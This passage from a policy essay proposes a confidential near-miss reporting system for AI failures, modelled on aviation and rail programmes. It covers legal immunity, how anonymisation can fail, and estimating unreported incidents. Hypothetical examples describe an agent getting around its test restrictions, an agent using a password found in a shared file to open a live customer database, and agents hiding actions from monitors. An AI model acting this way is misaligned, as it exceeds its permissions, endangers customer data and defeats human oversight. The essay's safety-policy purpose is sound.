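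It is also hard for staff to predict, when they write a report, whether it will be protected from disclosure. Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms PSQIA Privilege Limits MCARE Protection in Boyle Decision* summarises a 2025 case in which a hospital had written three reports. The court protected two and ordered the hospital to disclose the third, because the hospital had not shown that its safety committee had reviewed the events in it.

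The shield hasn't persuaded hospital staff to report most harm either. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had recorded only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't realised that an event was reportable.

The Kentucky ruling suggests a useful division for AI. A company whose system harms somebody should have to write a factual account that the victim can obtain. A confidential reporting system could then protect voluntary reports of near misses, because no victim would be denied information.

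### What AI companies and researchers have tried

Most recent AI proposals would serve companies or outside researchers better than frontline staff. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for outsiders who look for them in good faith, and a centre to pass each report to every developer it might affect. The centre would help with the TWA problem, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. That March, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. But the agreement is between companies, so an engineer whose director calls a near miss a false alarm cannot use it. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for a similar centre to share information about AI security threats. GovAI's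 safe harbours are closer to the aviation waiver, but they would protect companies, and staff would still need protection from their employers.

Companies have set up internal reporting channels, and SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous one. OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, is open 24 hours a day. AIWI found several weaknesses in OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. The promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding. The policy also doesn't assure staff that the company won't use legal privilege to keep an investigation's findings from a court, or make clear how independent the investigators are of the company's lawyers, personnel managers and executives. Even so, in January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full policy. Anthropic had described its own and promised to publish it.

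Almost no public information exists on how often staff use these channels. The Future of Life Institute reviewed whistleblowing at eight AI companies in late 2025 and listed lawsuits, leaks and dismissals, but no counts of internal reports. It also quoted the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which lists telling workers about the whistleblowing policy every year as an example of good practice. Companies could include in that annual message how many reports they received and how many led to a change. A low number of reports could mean that little went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. At OpenAI, distrust would be a plausible explanation after the dismissals in October 2026.

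### Who should receive the reports

A regulator such as the FTC would be a poor choice to run a reporting system for AI, just as the FAA was for aviation, because people are reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that can penalize them. An industry group would have the expertise, but its members would fund it, and engineers might doubt that it would keep their names from those members. A charity could be independent of government and industry, but employees who reported to it would have little legal protection.

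The best host would be a public body with technical staff and no power to punish. In the United States, that could be NIST, the federal standards agency, or NASA, which already runs such systems for aviation and rail. New York's law and SB 53 already protect some reports to such a body, so certain engineers could use it without waiting for a new statute. NASA's rail system costs about as much as its aviation system but handles only about 4,000 reports a year, at about $750 each. An AI reporting system would probably start near that cost per report, because it would get fewer reports than the aviation system and need specialists to understand them.

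Congress would still need to pass a law barring courts and other agencies from demanding the reports. NASA relies partly on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but those wouldn't stop a litigant's subpoena. The law should protect only the report itself. The company would have to keep the logs, and witnesses could still testify about what they saw.

Anyone who sees a failure should be able to report it, including data labellers, remote operators, outside testers and people at businesses that use AI agents. Reports from those businesses would make the system much more useful. There are only a handful of leading developers, but thousands of companies let agents work in their databases, and their staff will see failures that the developer never hears about. The law should also override any NDA that forbids a report, since a labeller in Nairobi can't be expected to ask a contractor in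 another country for permission.

The host should ask people who file reports for their names, without requiring them, so that it can follow up. Rail analysts phone people whose reports lack detail, but only 50 to 60% respond, even though they gave their contact details. For witnesses who won't give their names, the host could set up a secure inbox like the EU AI Office's.

### Immunity without a licence

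The railway agreements are a better model for AI companies than the FAA's waiver. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licence, so the government has much less to offer them. They fear losing their jobs or shares, and only their employer can promise not to take those. Each AI company that joined would promise in writing not to dismiss or discipline anyone, or withhold their shares, over an honest mistake they reported within 10 days of noticing it. As in a just culture, the promise would not cover recklessness or deliberate harm.

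The company needs a reason to sign. The government could promise not to use a near-miss report as evidence against the company, but could still investigate using evidence from other sources. Courts could also keep the report out of damages suits, as they do with NTSB findings on probable cause.

The aviation rule on crimes would need to change for an AI reporting system. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, someone may have committed a crime, even though nobody at the developer intended it. Under NASA's rule, analysts would send prosecutors the report and the name of the engineer who wrote it, so the system would lose many of the most useful near-miss reports. The host of an AI reporting system should forward a name only when the report suggests that a person meant to break the law.

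### How many people could have written it?

Removing the name from a report may not hide who wrote it. Staff at very small railways told Multer and colleagues that managers could identify people from the time of day or the type of job, and AI safety teams are often small too.

Suppose a developer employs 3,000 people, and one of them reports that an agent got around its restrictions during a test. If the reporting system's host publishes her account, each detail reduces the number of employees who could have made the report.

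| What readers learn | People who could have written it |
|---|---|
| The company | 3,000 |
| The writer tests agents (2% of staff) | 60 |
| She was testing a particular unreleased model (a quarter of the testers) | 15 |
| It happened on the night of March 11 (a fifth of those 15 were on duty) | 3 |
| She stopped the test herself | 1 |

The calculation is 3,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 3 people, and the last detail narrows those three to her. Each fraction has to be a share of the people left after the previous step, not of the whole company. If everyone testing that model had worked that night, the date would not have narrowed the group any further.

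The host could leave out the last detail and replace "the night of March 11" with "this spring", which brings the number of people who could have written the report back to 15. If it also wrote "an unreleased model" instead of the model's name, that number would rise to 60. A reasonable rule would be to publish nothing that fewer than 20 people could have written. The host won't have the company's shift rota, but it can ask the writer how many colleagues knew what she knew.

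Even 60 may be too optimistic, because her manager knows more than the public does. He may remember who complained about the restrictions in a meeting, or check which employees opened the test's transcript. So the host shouldn't ask the company for that transcript alone, but could ask for every agent test from the spring, which would take longer to search but wouldn't point to anyone.

At a company with eight employees, even heavy editing won't do much to hide who filed a report if readers know which company it is. The host would have to leave out the company's name and combine the report with similar ones from elsewhere. The Federal Railroad Administration has been testing another remedy for small railways, in which people from outside the railway review the reports.

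### What to publish, and when

Protecting the writer and warning others conflict most when the danger is urgent. A 30-day delay makes it harder to guess who wrote a report, but an attacker could use an unfixed weakness during that time. NASA's rail analysts now tell a railway about urgent hazards early, usually within five days. If people could get hurt, the host of an AI reporting system should call the developer the same day, after warning the writer that her manager may guess she wrote the report.

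If a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, the host should accept it only through an encrypted form and let few of its staff read it. The host could tell other developers which safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish, and the host could do the same. It should never publish some details, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. A host that holds reports of hundreds of unfixed weaknesses will also attract hackers, which is another reason to delete what it no longer needs.

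In the case of the deleted customer records, suppose an engineer at a different company had stopped a similar agent six weeks earlier. The host could have sent this alert to every business that had signed up:

> **AI agents may use passwords they find in shared files.** An engineer has told us that an AI agent assigned to clear out old test accounts found a password in a shared file and used it to open a live customer database. The engineer stopped it before it deleted anything. No alarm went off, because the password was valid, and the engineer noticed only because the agent was taking longer than usual. If you use agents to maintain databases, please check today whether they can read any file that contains a password. Until you have moved those passwords, please have a person approve every deletion from a live system. If you have seen something like this, please tell us, even if nothing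 went wrong. We will not tell your employer who you are.

The alert leaves out the company, the model and the date, and a reader can check her own files without them. If the fault had been in one particular model, the host would have had to name it, and the developer should have had a chance to correct the facts before the alert was published.

### Liability and publicity

A company's lawyers will object that every near-miss report shows the company knew of a danger. If a similar failure later injures someone, the victim's lawyer will ask why nobody fixed it. A legal bar on using the report would help the company only a little, because the victim's lawyer could still ask the engineer what she knew. The lawyer should be able to ask, because a company that learns of a danger and ignores it ought to be liable. A company that fixed the danger can cite the fix in its defense.

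Critics of the companies will worry that a developer could advertise its high number of reports as proof of an open culture, or tell legislators that a voluntary system makes compulsory reports unnecessary. The FAA's circular deals with the second problem by stating that the programme doesn't replace any report the rules already require. An AI law should do the same. To discourage boasting, the host could publish totals for the whole industry and bar companies from using their own in advertising. A company's total would be poor evidence of safety anyway, since the company could raise it by asking staff to report trivial faults.

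### Estimating what nobody reported

A company can use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose that in one year its automatic monitors flag 40 incidents, its staff report 25, and 10 incidents are on both lists. Together the two sources found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different incidents.

The monitors caught 10 of the 25 incidents that staff reported, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all incidents, then the 40 they flagged imply a total of 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the sizes of the two lists, divided by the number of incidents on both: 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. Staff and monitors together caught 55 different incidents, which leaves 45 that neither caught.

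Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. With an overlap of only 10, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A small-sample version of the formula gives 96, with a 95% range of about 60 to 130.

The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the monitors are as likely to catch an incident that staff reported as one that staff did not report. This assumption could be false in several ways.

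- **Some incidents are easy for both to notice.** A crash that stops a service will set off an alarm and annoy everybody. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, suppose there were another 60 incidents in which an agent hid its actions so well that neither source could have caught them. The true total would be 160, but the lists would look exactly the same and the formula would still give 100.
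- **An alarm prompts people to report.** This also makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.
- **People don't report what a monitor has already flagged.** Suppose staff noticed 30 incidents, including 15 that the monitors had caught, but didn't bother to report five of those 15. With full reporting, the estimate would have been 40 × 30 / 15 = 80, so 100 is too high.

False alarms are a separate source of error, and they inflate the estimate. If 8 of the 40 flags were mistakes and staff had reported none of those 8, the corrected estimate would be 32 × 25 / 10 = 80.

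Researchers have used the same approach to estimate how many workplace injuries official figures miss. In 2006 Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared the US government's injury survey for Michigan with several other records, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses, or up to 68% when the researchers included an estimate of those missing from every list. The true share may be higher, because a worker who tells nobody that her injury happened at work will probably not appear on any list.

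An AI company that wants to try this has to recognise when a monitor's alert and a person's report describe the same incident, which requires dates, times and system names. A confidential system removes these details, so the analysts should compare the lists before they delete anything, and give the company only the three totals.
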